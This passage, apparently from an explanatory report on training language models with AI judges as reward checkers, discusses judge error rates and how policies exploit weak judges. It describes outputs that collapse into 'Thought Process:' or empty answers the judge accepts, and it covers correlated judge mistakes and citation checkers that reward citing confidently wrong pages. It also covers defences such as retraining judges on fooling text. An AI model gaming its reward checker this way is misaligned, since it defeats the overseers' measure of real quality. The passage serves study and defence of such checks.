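The checker in such a reward is usually another language model, and its mistakes can be systematic. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak judge marking responses against lists of criteria wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. For science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. Both pairs give a J of at least 0.75. If the errors were random, they would do no more than slow training.

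They did harm in practice. During training with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, that share did not grow. Even so, other judges that did not use the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The criteria evidently left something out, which a more accurate judge can't fix.

Policies have also found much cruder tricks. With one vulnerable judge, 94% of a policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Gupta and Joshi describe a defence in which researchers searched for text that fooled the judge and then retrained the judge on that text. Average false positives during policy training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had collapsed did so again. A new search still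 found text that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

Requiring several supported statements helps against random mistakes. If errors were independent and occurred at the science judge's rates, three unsupported statements would all pass only 0.8% of the time, while three supported ones would all pass 87% of the time. But a phrase that fools the judge about one statement would probably fool it about all three. Adding judges may not help much, since nine leading models used as judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes.

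A claim checker could also repeat BERT's mistake and accept the article about Schnitzler's stories as support for his birthplace. A developer could test for this by replacing the names in both the claim and the page with invented ones and seeing whether the checker rejects claims it had accepted. Running the check on masked text during training might prevent the problem, but it would also remove some legitimate evidence.

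Even a perfect check of this kind establishes only that a page supports a claim. If a web page wrongly says that Schnitzler was born in Prague, a response that repeats this and cites the page passes. Because the policy chooses what to cite, training could teach it to prefer pages that state things boldly over pages that are right. A true claim that no page states outright would get no reward. Comparing the response with a trusted answer catches the Prague error, but when no trusted answer exists, someone has to judge the sources as well as the claims.
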